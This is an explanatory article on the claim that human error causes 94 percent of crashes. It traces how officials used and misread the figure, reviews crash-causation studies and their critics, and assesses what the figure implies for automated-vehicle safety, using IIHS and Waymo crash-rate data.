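By 2020 the claim was common among state transport departments, and Streetsblog collected examples in an investigation that October. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents those departments, wrote on Facebook in December 2019 that, according to NHTSA, "94 percent of crashes are caused by human error". In a video a few months later, AASHTO called human error "the cause of 94 percent of all serious crashes". Iowa's department used the claim in a campaign for zero deaths, and Utah's used it in videos promoting automated vehicles.

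Drive Ohio, the state's office for new transport technology, made the strongest claim. At the 2017 hearing, Danielson had spoken of a "long-term potential" to remove the human factor from "the crash equation". Drive Ohio's 2020 annual report dropped that qualification and credited NHTSA with the view that once automated vehicles join the crash equation, human error "can then be omitted from it".

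When Streetsblog's reporter posted a link to the Ohio report online, Matt Bruning, a spokesman for the state's transport department, replied with links to NHTSA's own pages. On one of them, about automated vehicles, the agency wrote that the vehicles' potential to save lives was rooted in "one critical and tragic fact", that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error". The page had earlier tied crashes to "human choice", and the agency adopted the stronger, more solemn wording some time after February 2017. A state official who checked the claim with NHTSA, its source, would therefore have seen it confirmed.

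NHTSA's staff may also have forgotten the distinction. Albert wrote in the Popular Science excerpt that he exchanged emails with a press office representative and spoke to them by phone for half an hour, but they could not explain how "drivers cause 94 percent of all crashes" differed from what the survey had found. A few years earlier, officials had told Smith that they avoided such language on purpose.

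### A resident's testimony in Maine

In 2021, a resident of Weston sent Maine's legislature a three-sentence statement supporting a bill, LD 712, with Singh's two-page summary attached. The resident wrote that, according to the federal government, drivers cause 94 percent of traffic accidents and mechanical failure causes only 2 percent. The resident also wrote that there was no data at all to suggest that vehicle safety inspections make roads safer, and asked legislators to pass the bill.

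The attached NHTSA summary undercuts the argument, because it includes Singh's warning that researchers had not inspected the vehicles in detail. Steering, suspension, transmission and engine problems together account for 3 percent of the vehicle-related crashes in his table, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Researchers at the roadside usually can't find these kinds of faults, though a mechanic with a lift can.

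A better count of vehicle faults still wouldn't have shown whether inspections work. Some states required inspections during the survey years, so a low share of crashes from vehicle faults could mean either that cars rarely fail and inspections are useless, or that inspections were preventing such crashes. Telling which would require comparing crashes with and without inspections, and the survey did not do that. Even a 2 percent share may matter, since it represented an estimated 44,000 crashes in two and a half years.

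The resident may have been right about inspections. The case is useful because the legislators had the claim and the warning in the same file, yet the argument did not account for the warning. Officials who quoted the 94 percent figure in speeches had left out the warning.

### Officials' replies

Streetsblog asked several of the organizations to explain their use of the figure. Utah's transport department and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, declined to comment. Bruning said the figure was widely used but that Ohio had heard "interesting feedback about why it may not tell the whole story". He added that engineering would be meaningless if drivers did not pay attention.

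Patrick McKenna, then AASHTO's president and head of Missouri's transport department, replied that his intent was "not to assign fault" but to stress everyone's part in preventing deaths. Streetsblog was unconvinced, because McKenna had told a Senate committee in February 2020 that over 90 percent of fatal crashes "are a result of human error". He may well not have meant to blame anyone, since a person can cause a crash without being at fault. But NHTSA had warned against reading the critical reason as either fault or cause, and McKenna addressed only fault.

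Steve Gent, Iowa's director of traffic and safety, had the same difficulty. He said his department was generalizing from the study and not referring to any individual crash. But he repeated the misreading in his defense by saying that the department used the research to educate people about "the best estimated cause of crashes in our country".

### Homendy's demand and the removal

The criticism reached a wider audience on November 26, 2021, when The Atlantic published *The Deadly Myth That Human Error Causes Most Car Crashes* by the journalist David Zipper. The article discussed the statistic alongside a rise of more than 10 percent in US road deaths over a decade in which they had fallen across most of the developed world. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *The deadly myth that human error causes most car crashes* (2021), Zipper imagined a driver who enters a town at 40 miles per hour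 on a foggy day and hits a pedestrian. The limit has dropped to 25, but the lanes are as wide as before and something partly hides the only sign. Zipper used the example to show how much a critical reason can leave out. However, the survey's coders might not all have blamed the driver's speed, since one of them attributed to the road a crash in which leaves completely covered a stop sign.

In December, a group of safety organizations wrote to Pete Buttigieg, Chao's successor. The group included Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Auto Safety. They argued that continued use of the figure "ignores the complexities of crashes" and undermines the Safe System approach, a policy based on the premise that people will make mistakes and that designers and authorities share responsibility for the result. The Biden administration had said it supported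 this approach, but NHTSA's website still carried the "tragic fact".

Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the NTSB, made that contradiction public in an Associated Press interview on January 18, 2022, which Transport Topics carried as *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She called the statistic "dangerous" and said that the wording had to change and that it relieved everyone else of responsibility, including the Department of Transportation. NHTSA promised the same day to update its website soon "to address that characterization of the data", according to a longer version of the story in Sentinel Colorado.

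The story's first sentence also added a distortion by describing the government's statistic as the share of serious crashes "solely" due to driver error. NHTSA's page had not used that word, although many readers had probably understood the statistic that way.

NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to *'It Ain't 94 Percent'*, Streetsblog USA's interview with Homendy published on January 31, 2022. The department then released a national safety strategy built on the Safe System approach. Homendy told the site that both the number and how people used it had bothered her. She said that once NHTSA put the number on the automated-vehicle page, people in that industry used it to argue that their cars would fix the problem. She included her own agency, the NTSB, in her criticism and said it was also reconsidering how it talked about crashes.

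### Use in 2025 and 2026

Copies of the sentence remained online after the federal government removed it from one of its pages. In August 2026, an Alabama state safety site still carried the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 foreword, including its statement that human error is the major factor in "94 percent of all fatal crashes". The state had left an old text online rather than made a new claim, but visitors could not tell from the sentence that the federal government had since dropped the figure from its own site.

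Some newer writing on automated vehicles starts from different evidence. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* told Congress that there was no consensus on the technology's safety benefits or on how to evaluate them. That is much more cautious than the service's 2017 line about human errors "that autonomous vehicles could reduce". Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026) argues strongly for driverless cars and mentions drivers who text, fall asleep or drive home drunk, much as Rosekind did ten years earlier. But it doesn't use the 94 percent figure, and bases its case on the crash rates per mile of automated cars and human drivers.

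## Is it false that human error causes most crashes?

Human error probably does cause most crashes, if that means most crashes would not have happened without some road user's mistake. Investigators in several countries have found a human factor in about nine crashes in ten, and drivers make mistakes much more often just before a crash than at other times. But nobody has shown that human error alone explains 94 percent of crashes, or that 94 percent would be prevented if drivers stopped making mistakes.

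Some specialists doubt that even the nine-in-ten figure means much. Ezra Hauer, a retired engineering professor at the University of Toronto, and David Shinar, who worked on the Indiana study, argue that it comes largely from how investigators define a cause.

### A result built into the definition

In his slides for the Ontario Road Safety Forum (2019), Hauer points out that a moment before a crash, only the road users involved can still prevent it. A driver can brake in the last two seconds, when it is too late for a highway department to build a roundabout. If investigators look for causes in those last moments, they will find that road users caused nearly every crash, whatever the state of the roads. He therefore calls the Indiana result "preordained". In his 2020 paper, he calls such a result a "quasi-finding" that gives "false respectability" to safety programs aimed mainly at road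 users.

The objection applies most strongly to the US survey's "critical reason", which is defined as the immediate reason for an event late in the lead-up to the crash. The Indiana team used a broader rule that combined the but-for test with a set of standards, but Hauer argues that it still leaves out three kinds of factor.

Some factors raise the risk of crashes, but an investigator can't tell which crashes they caused. Suppose narrow lanes raise the number of crashes on a road from 100 to 120 a year. The lanes account for 20 crashes, but nothing at the scene shows which 20. For any one crash, the chance that wider lanes would have prevented it is one in six, far below the 80 percent confidence that the Indiana team wanted for a probable cause. A team could investigate all 120 crashes, rightly decline to name the lanes each time, and report that lane width caused none of them.

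Other factors aren't counted because they meet current standards. A junction that follows the design manual isn't deficient, so it can't count as a cause, even if a different layout would have far fewer crashes.

The rule also leaves out protections that were never in place. Hauer's example is a crash from the federal truck study in which an SUV turned left at a traffic light into the path of a tow truck. Some signals let drivers turn left when they see a gap in oncoming traffic, while others stop oncoming traffic and give turning cars a green arrow. A green arrow of this kind might well have prevented the crash, but the coders recorded no environmental factor. Hauer asks why. The likely reason is that the signal was working as intended, and coders don't usually list equipment that a junction lacks.

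Hauer would define a cause as any circumstance or action that would have changed the probability or severity of such crashes if it had been different. UTTRI, the University of Toronto's transport research institute, summarized his case for this definition after a 2020 webinar. Courts use the but-for test to decide who is liable, and he sees no reason it should suit people who want to prevent crashes. He also argued that a road user's actions seconds before a crash will almost always pass the but-for test, but almost nothing that happens minutes before can.

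That last claim is too strong. In one of the US survey's cases, the researcher named a stop sign hidden by leaves as the critical reason, even though the leaves had been growing for weeks. The Indiana team used the test that Hauer criticizes and found a probable environmental cause in a third of accidents. The share they attributed to people wasn't fixed in advance either, since they were certain of a human cause in only 70.7 percent of accidents.

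Hauer's argument shows that these studies undercount road causes, but it doesn't show that they overcount human ones. If the SUV driver failed to look and a green arrow would have prevented the crash, both the lapse and the missing arrow are but-for causes. Recording the missing arrow would raise the environmental share without lowering the human share. Hauer's own definition is so broad that nearly every crash would have a human, a road and a vehicle cause, so all three shares would approach 100 percent.

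### What counts as normal

Shinar's argument could lower the share of crashes attributed to human error. Investigators have to decide what is normal before they can call anything a failure, and Shinar points out that they set the threshold for "abnormal" very differently for drivers, roads and vehicles. The lower they set it for one of these, the more causes of that type they will find.

He asks his audience to picture a 50-year-old driver in a 2002 Toyota Yaris who takes a curve on an old rural road at 90 kilometers per hour and runs off the road. An investigator who expects drivers to slow down for curves will name the driver as the cause. One who expects old roads to meet modern standards might name the curve, and one who expects every car to have the latest safety equipment might name the Yaris. All three could be describing the crash accurately.

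The Indiana team held drivers to stricter standards than cars, and Shinar questions whether it is reasonable to expect people to be alert and attentive all the time. In *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019), he attributes the idea that human error accounts for about 90 percent of crashes to "a threshold bias".

Green, in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, distinguishes crashes that a driver could possibly have avoided from those that a driver would probably have avoided. He suspects that investigators have counted the first kind as driver error, which includes many people who reacted about as well as anyone does. He thinks the true figure is far below 90 percent, but he gives no estimate and grants that drivers cause "many and perhaps most" accidents.

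Green also quotes Shinar as saying at a conference in the 1980s that the Indiana study "never purported to say that these are the cause of the accidents". This is a little generous to the study, which had "causes" in its title and used the word for anything that passed its test. But the team never claimed that a human cause was a crash's only cause.

Shinar's table of six studies gives these percentages:

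| Study | Crashes | Human | Environment | Vehicle | Total shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1975 | 2,130 | 94 | 28 | 8 | 130 |
| Indiana, 1977 | 420 | 93 | 34 | 13 | 140 |
| US study of unsafe driving acts, 1999 | 723 | 99 | 5 | 1 | 105 |
| US crash causation survey, 2008 | 6,950 | 97 | 33 | 12 | 132 |
| Germany, 2009 | 248 | 97 | 6 | 2 | 105 |
| US naturalistic driving study, 2016 | 905 | 88 | 12 | 0.1 | 100 |

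The fourth row covers the survey behind the 94 percent. Researchers attributed 2 percent of crashes to roads and weather when they had to choose one critical reason, but the environmental share is 33 percent when Shinar counts every kind of factor. The row contains a mistake, because its three shares add up to 142 but it gives the total as 132. The total would be right if the vehicle share were 2 or the environmental share were 23, so the environmental share is probably between about a quarter and a third. It also probably includes crashes in which an environmental factor was present but did not contribute, since the survey's researchers did not judge whether such factors had contributed.

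The human share barely changes across four decades and three countries, while the environmental share ranges from 5 to 34 percent. Roads and weather surely don't differ that much in how often they contribute to crashes, so the investigators' rules for assigning causes must explain a good part of the range. A team that sets out to study unsafe driving will record less about the road. The 2016 study relied on in-car cameras, which are more likely to record a glance at a phone than a worn brake pad.

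Shinar asks whether the steady human share reflects the crashes or "our mindset". The table can't settle this, because the share would be high if mistakes really were necessary for nearly all crashes, but also if every team expected too much of drivers.

### The Oxfordshire inquiry of 1937

An early British inquiry shows how much the share of accidents attributed to roads can change when investigators hold roads to a higher standard. Oxfordshire County Council staff studied four years of fatal accidents, 148 in all, in which 162 people died. Shinar credits the count of human causes to the police and the count of road defects to engineers, but Commercial Motor's *Better Roads Will Save Lives* (1937) attributes both to the county's own inquiry. By that account, one team reached both results by asking two questions about the same accidents.

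The team found human error in 146 of the 148 accidents. They then imagined that the county had rebuilt its roads as the government recommended, with features such as dual carriageways, and judged that road defects had contributed to 76 percent of the accidents. They judged that "ordinary" defects, which the county could fix without such major works, had contributed to 87 accidents, or 59 percent. Bends and curves made up 40 percent of these ordinary defects.

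According to *Road Accidents* (1937), a Daily Telegraph column carried by New Zealand's Evening Post, human error was the sole cause of just over 24 percent of the Oxfordshire accidents. In the remaining three-quarters or so, the team thought either better conduct or a better road would have prevented the deaths.

The same column reports a national police count in which chief constables assigned a sole or chief cause to each of 100,000 accidents in 1936. They blamed human error for 88,000, vehicles for 3,300, and road conditions and tramways together for 2,500. Assigning one cause per accident had produced nearly the same split as in the US survey seventy years later.

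These were accidents of all kinds, while Oxfordshire's were all fatal, but the gap is just as wide for fatal accidents alone. Commercial Motor's *Road Safety and How to Secure It* (1937) reports a speech by Norman Hardie of the British Road Federation, a lobby for road transport. He said the Ministry of Transport had found that road conditions played any part in only 214 of 6,000 fatal accidents, or under 4 percent. He complained that the ministry in effect told the police to count only things like dangerous surfaces and blind corners as road defects.

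Hardie also anticipated Hauer's point about missing protections. The ministry itself was recommending bypasses and the separation of opposing traffic for safety, so he argued that their absence should count as a contributory cause. His federation wanted the government to borrow heavily to build roads, which gave him an interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

The Spectator's *Speed—Safe and Dangerous* (1937) quotes the county surveyor, G. T. Bennett, as reporting that excessive speed "could not be proved" to have contributed to more than one of the 148 accidents. Bennett required proof before blaming speed, but he counted a road as defective if it fell short of a road that did not yet exist. The magazine's motoring writer welcomed his conclusion about speed but still found the number hard to reconcile with how people drove in the county.

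The county also tested its ideas by improving 60 road junctions. In the four years before the work, these junctions had 11 fatal, 22 serious and 116 minor accidents, or about 8 fatal or serious accidents and 29 minor ones a year. In the 12 months after the work, they had no fatal accidents, 2 serious ones and 24 minor ones. Fatal and serious accidents fell sharply, though some of the fall might have happened anyway if the county chose junctions that had recently had an unusually high number of accidents.

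When an MP raised the results in Parliament, a minister replied that fatal accidents in Oxfordshire had gone up (Hansard, 1937). The MP answered that the new accidents hadn't happened where the county had improved the roads. About six weeks later, the transport minister said he was satisfied that the risk had fallen at those places (Hansard, 1938). Human error had been present in 99 percent of the county's fatal accidents, yet changing the roads seems to have prevented some of them.

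### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

People who defend the figure can point out that researchers have often found similar ones. The National Academies' *What Causes Roadway Crashes?* (2024), a chapter in a handbook for American road safety staff, cites the Indiana study and the NHTSA survey alongside newer work. The most recent study it cites, a 2023 analysis by Dong and Wood, used detailed federal crash records from 2010 to 2020 and found a human factor or error in more than 95 percent of crashes.

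A French study found at least one human factor in 92 percent of fatal accidents, a similar result, along with an infrastructure factor in 30 percent, a vehicle factor in 20 percent and traffic conditions in 18 percent, according to *Crash causation*, Wegman's 2022 talk to road safety specialists. For the study, 36 road safety staff coded police reports on 2,878 accidents from 2015 (ITF, *FLAM*, 2022). In his talk, Wegman called using police reports to assess causes "extremely naive, biased, and non-productive", because the police look for violations. His warning would also apply to the French figure for human factors.

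More studies like these can't resolve the objections from Hauer and Shinar, because the new teams may share the old teams' assumptions. Applying the same rules for identifying errors to both crashes and ordinary driving is more informative. If investigators were simply calling normal behavior an error, they should find errors about as often on trips without a crash.

Virginia Tech researchers made this comparison in 2016, using data from the same driving study that Khattak and colleagues used. The study followed more than 3,500 volunteers for a year or two each. The researchers examined 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage and nearly 20,000 short samples of uneventful driving. They found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in nearly 90 percent of the crashes.

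*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, 2016) reports its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of finding a behavior in a crash with the odds of finding it in ordinary driving. Because crashes are rare, it roughly equals the factor by which the behavior multiplies the risk. The odds ratio was 2.0 for distraction overall, 2.2 for talking on a handheld phone, 6.1 for texting and 12.2 for dialing. It was about 13 for speeding and nearly 10 for driving while visibly angry, sad or upset.

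The method can also find that a behavior isn't associated with higher risk, which wouldn't happen if it were bound to attribute crashes to drivers. Interacting with a child in the back seat was associated with a lower risk than the baseline. *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, a set of slides by Dingus, reports hands-free phone use in only 2 of the 905 crashes.

Young, in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, gives the counts needed to go from "present in" to "attributable to":

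| Factor | Present in crashes | Present in ordinary driving | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting activity | 68.3% | 51.9% | 34% |
| Driver error | 73.7% | 9.0% | 71% |

The last column gives the attributable fraction, calculated from the other two columns. Distraction was present in two-thirds of the crashes, but only about a third are attributable to it, because drivers were doing something distracting about half the time anyway. The attributable fractions for distraction and error can't be added, since many drivers were both distracted and making an error.

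Impairment was present in 1.9 percent of ordinary driving. The share of ordinary driving with at least one driver factor was therefore between 52 percent, if errors and impairment occurred only alongside distraction, and 63 percent, if the three never overlapped. Shinar puts the share of crashes with a human factor at 88 percent. Those numbers give a rough attributable fraction of 68 to 75 percent for all the driver factors together, which is well below 94 percent but still most crashes.

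This estimate may be too high. When Young checked a revised version of the database, the share of crashes with a driver error had dropped from 73.7 to 50.7 percent, while the share of ordinary driving with an error had hardly changed. He considered the difference immaterial to his own analysis, but it cuts the fraction of crashes attributable to driver error from 71 to 46 percent.

Different labels may explain part of the drop. Coders could enter "distracted" as a driver behavior when they described a crash, but not when they described ordinary driving. Young argues that distraction shouldn't count as a driver error at all. Khattak and colleagues' figures from the same driving study had already suggested that coders treated distraction as an error mainly when a crash followed, and the difference in labels supports that suspicion.

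Hindsight may also have affected the result for speeding. Young found that the original category combined drivers who exceeded the speed limit, with an odds ratio of 5.4, and drivers who stayed within the limit but exceeded a "safe speed", with an odds ratio of 71.5. The speed limit is the same whether or not a crash follows, but a safe speed is a judgment, and it is easy to judge a speed unsafe after watching a car slide off the road. The lower odds ratio is therefore more believable. Its margin of error runs from 2.7 to 10.1, so speeding matters even at the low end.

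Dingus acknowledges that the odds ratios are higher because the team compared each behavior with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Drivers fall short of that for more than half of their time on the road, so the attributable fraction estimates the share of crashes that would be avoided if everyone drove unusually well. The study gives good evidence that behavior changes risk, but it didn't test what would have happened to the same drivers on better roads.

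### The Safe System approach

Much of the argument over the 94 percent figure is about which remedies to pursue. Shinar's example of grooved road edges showed that a remedy needn't be of the same kind as the cause, so a human share of 90 percent does not mean that 90 percent of the effort should go into changing behavior.

The Safe System approach starts from the same idea. Shinar's slides list two principles besides its premises about human mistakes and shared responsibility. The human body can tolerate only so much force, and every part of the system should be strong enough to give people some protection if another part fails. Individuals must still take care and obey the law.

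This often means accepting that an error will happen and making sure that nobody dies from it. A barrier down the middle of a highway can stop a sleeping driver from hitting a truck head-on, even though it does nothing to keep the driver awake. The Dutch version is meant to keep vehicles of very different weights, speeds and directions apart, and to make roads so consistent that drivers can tell what to expect.

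Wegman illustrates the approach with a high-speed train that derailed in northern Spain in 2013, killing 80 passengers. The driver had reportedly just been on the phone and took a sharp curve at twice the limit of 80 kilometers per hour. Official investigators held him "exclusively" responsible. But the line had no alert to warn him, and someone had deliberately switched off the automatic control system that could have served as a last safeguard. The driver did make a mistake, but a railway designed to allow for such mistakes could have prevented the deaths.

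A high share for human error is therefore not evidence against the Safe System approach, which assumes that people will make mistakes. The safety groups that wrote to Buttigieg had good reason to object to how officials used the 94 percent, but one can accept that people err before nearly every crash and still conclude that roads should be more forgiving. The National Academies' chapter does something similar when it accepts the high figures and then explains to road engineers how a layout can demand more than drivers can do.

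They also claim, less carefully, that about 57 percent of the crashes involving driver error are due to behavior such as drunk driving, road rage and fatigue, and about 30 percent to designs that overload road users. The 57 percent appears to come from the Indiana study, where it was the share of accidents whose only probable causes were human, and many of those drivers had simply failed to look properly.

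Specialists still disagree about whether to study causes at all. Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, recommend dropping the word "causation", because they think it always directs attention to the road user and away from seat belts, sensible speed limits, roundabouts and median barriers. Hauer wants to keep the word and redefine it. Fondzenyuy, Usami and colleagues (2024), in *Developing improved crash prevention approaches through in-depth investigation of motorcycle crash causation*, want investigators to trace the whole chain of events and look for remedies at every point, not just the first or last cause.

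Shinar and Hauer edited a journal issue on the subject and wrote in their editorial, *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024), that the contributors "often differ in their conclusions". The editorial left open basic questions, including whether in-depth crash studies are helpful and whether anyone can avoid comparing the costs and benefits of remedies. The second question is awkward for the Safe System approach because almost any road could be more forgiving, and a county can't decide which junction to rebuild first from the principle that authorities share responsibility.

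### Which wordings hold up

The evidence supports some versions of the claim much better than others.

| Wording | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| In the US survey, the critical reason lay with a driver in about 94 percent of crashes | Accurate, but only useful to readers who know what a critical reason is |
| Investigators find a human factor in about nine crashes in ten | Well supported, though it depends on what they expect of drivers |
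| Human error is a cause of most crashes | Probably true |
| Human error is the only cause of most crashes | Depends on the standard for roads: 24 percent in Oxfordshire, 57 in Indiana, 65 in Britain in the 1970s |
| Human error causes 94 percent of crashes | Misleading, because it suggests that everything else causes only 6 percent |
| Without human error, 94 percent of crashes would not happen | Unsupported, since the survey did not measure this |

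Critics have overstated their case too. After Homendy called for the figure's removal, Vice wrote that the statistic "is made up" and that there was no good evidence that human error causes most crashes. The first claim is wrong. NHTSA's researchers went to thousands of crash scenes, interviewed the people involved and recorded a result that other teams have roughly matched. Officials then misdescribed that result. The second claim goes too far, given how much more often drivers speed, text or make errors just before a crash than at other times.

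The last action before a crash usually belongs to a human, as Vice's writer said, and sometimes that action is a cause of the crash. If a driver falls asleep on a straight, dry road and drifts into oncoming traffic, the collision would not have happened if the driver had stayed awake, even if a median barrier would also have prevented it. The writer was therefore wrong that the last action means "absolutely nothing" about the cause. The writer also suggests that finding the real cause would take a thorough investigation by the NTSB or the local police, but neither would be likely to attribute a lower share of crashes to human error. The police look for violations, and Green cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations, in 26 of which the agency had attributed the accident to a human.

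## Did the figure predict how many crashes automated driving would prevent?

The 94 percent figure described the last failure before crashes in cars driven by people. It contained no information about how a machine would drive, so it did not predict how many crashes automated driving would prevent. Many people used it as a forecast anyway. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, summed up their reasoning for AutoVision News, saying that if human error causes 94 percent of crashes, computers will be "almost 20 times safer because they don't make human errors". *Autonomous Driving*, a page by the German research organization Fraunhofer, describes the same inference, in which automated cars have only the remaining 6 percent of crashes. Going from 100 crashes to 6 would make driving about 17 times safer, so "almost 20" is somewhat high even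 if the inference is accepted.

Bryant Walker Smith had warned against this in 2013. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, he called the claim that human error helps cause some 90 percent of crashes "a fine place to start discussions" about automation, but said they should not end there.

### What the inference assumes

Suppose H is the share of crashes that would not have happened without a driver's error. Let e be the share of those crashes that an automated system avoids, and let a be the number of new crashes it causes, as a fraction of the old total. Then:

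fall in crashes = H × e − a

Anyone who infers "94 percent fewer crashes" from "94 percent human error" assumes that the machine makes none of the driver's errors (e = 1) and adds none of its own (a = 0). In the county with 100 crashes, where H was 0.9, the automated system that cut the total to 38 had an e of 0.8 and an a of 0.1. The formula also holds only if machines replace every driver and people travel as much as they did before.

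Koopman disputes both assumptions. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a House subcommittee that computers make some of the same mistakes as people, often for different reasons, and "will make plenty of their own".

Automated cars can make mistakes that human drivers also make, such as failing to recognize an object. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Its software had trouble identifying her, didn't predict that she would cross the road and failed to take the right evasive action. The Dallas Observer reported that federal investigators who watched video of crashes involving robotaxis from another company, Avride, saw the cars merge into other vehicles, fail to slow down behind cars and hit stationary objects.

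Other failures are much less like human errors. Koopman told Congress about robotaxis that ran over pressurized fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) thinks a human driver would probably have stopped.

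Some failures fit both descriptions. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that Austin's school district counted at least 19 occasions in one autumn when driverless taxis from Waymo passed stopped school buses. Five came after Waymo said it had updated the software. People also pass stopped school buses, but a fault in shared software can make a whole fleet repeat the same mistake.

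These cases show that e is below 1 and a is above 0, but not by how much, because a list of failures doesn't include the crashes the machines avoided.

### Where "a third" came from

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US auto insurers, tried to put a number on the machine's share of the driver's errors. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the survey behind the 94 percent. They reviewed more than 5,000 of its crashes and, instead of keeping one critical reason for each, sorted all the driver-related factors into five types:

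| Type of factor | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% had only this type |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal maneuvers, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive action, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | 17% |

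The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, and assumed that these vehicles would prevent all the crashes in the first two rows and none of the others. Adding 23 and 10 gives 33 percent, which became "a third". The last three rows add up to 81 percent, more than the remaining 67 percent of crashes, because one crash could have several types of factor.

The assumption about the other crashes was a thought experiment about design. IIHS's press release *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) said that automated vehicles might prevent only around a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". A car that speeds because its passenger is in a hurry would still have crashes caused by speeding. The institute said designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to avoid the other two-thirds.

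Even with that condition, the estimate could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the researchers credited the machine only with crashes in which perception was the only type of driver factor. If a driver was speeding while looking at a phone, they counted that crash in the remaining two-thirds, though an attentive machine going just as fast might have stopped in time. The estimate may be too high because the researchers assumed perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned, which sets a to zero. The Uber car's trouble identifying Herzberg was a perception failure, the kind of error the researchers assumed would disappear.

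Some press coverage dropped the condition, much as officials had dropped the warning attached to the 94 percent. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported that the remaining crashes came from mistakes that self-driving systems "are not equipped to handle any better than human drivers". IIHS had described a choice designers could make, but the article presented it as a limit of the technology.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected to the study's premise. It argued that automated cars can also prevent crashes caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws, since nobody has to program a car to do either. By its reading of the study's numbers, 72 percent of crashes would then be avoidable. The extra 39 points are close to the 41 percent of crashes with a planning or deciding factor. The group's figure is also conditional, because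 it requires cars that never take those risks and never fail in new ways.

IIHS and the industry group disagreed less than you would think from their numbers. Both thought that a car designed to drive cautiously could prevent far more than a third of crashes. They disagreed about whether to assume companies would build one.

### Counting crashes per mile

A more direct approach is to let automated vehicles drive and compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. This measures the net effect of the errors automation prevents and the ones it introduces, without requiring anyone to decide what caused each crash.

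Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers requires counting the same kind of crash for both, which is difficult. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 that included almost any physical contact. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

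In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of each incident. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads or under manual control, and events that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, together 22 percent of the 736, and counted both groups.

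Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver, all off freeways, and had 64 qualifying crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. People driving off freeways in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

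The result depends heavily on the coders' judgment. The study's tables make it possible to see what other choices would have done to Waymo's rate:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 driverless incidents | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row isn't a fair comparison, because it sets every collision Waymo reported, however minor, against only the human crashes that reached the police. But it shows how someone could use the same records to argue that driverless cars are dangerous. The 68 percent figure is hard to attribute to generous coding. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the coders would have had to miss more than two-thirds of them.

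Teoh and colleagues also found that the companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the incidents coded "yes", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 16 percent of those coded "no". They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many robotaxi crashes. That is doubtful, since the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, slightly more than the 159 the coders counted. But the difference is far too small to change the overall result.

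The gap between Waymo and human drivers varied between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to support a conclusion. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police, and the injury figures support that. In San Francisco, 53 percent of the human drivers' reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that fewer minor crashes reach San Francisco's records. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting. For injury crashes alone, which drivers are more likely to report, Waymo's rate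 was 76 percent lower than the human drivers' rate in San Francisco and 81 percent lower in Phoenix.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's analysis covers much more driving. Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes that would have injured someone over more than 270 million miles. The company's safety page reports an 82 percent reduction in such crashes and a 95 percent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death.

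Waymo's 82 percent and IIHS's 68 percent measure different outcomes. The 68 percent covers all crashes that a person would report to the police, including those that only damaged a car. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's.

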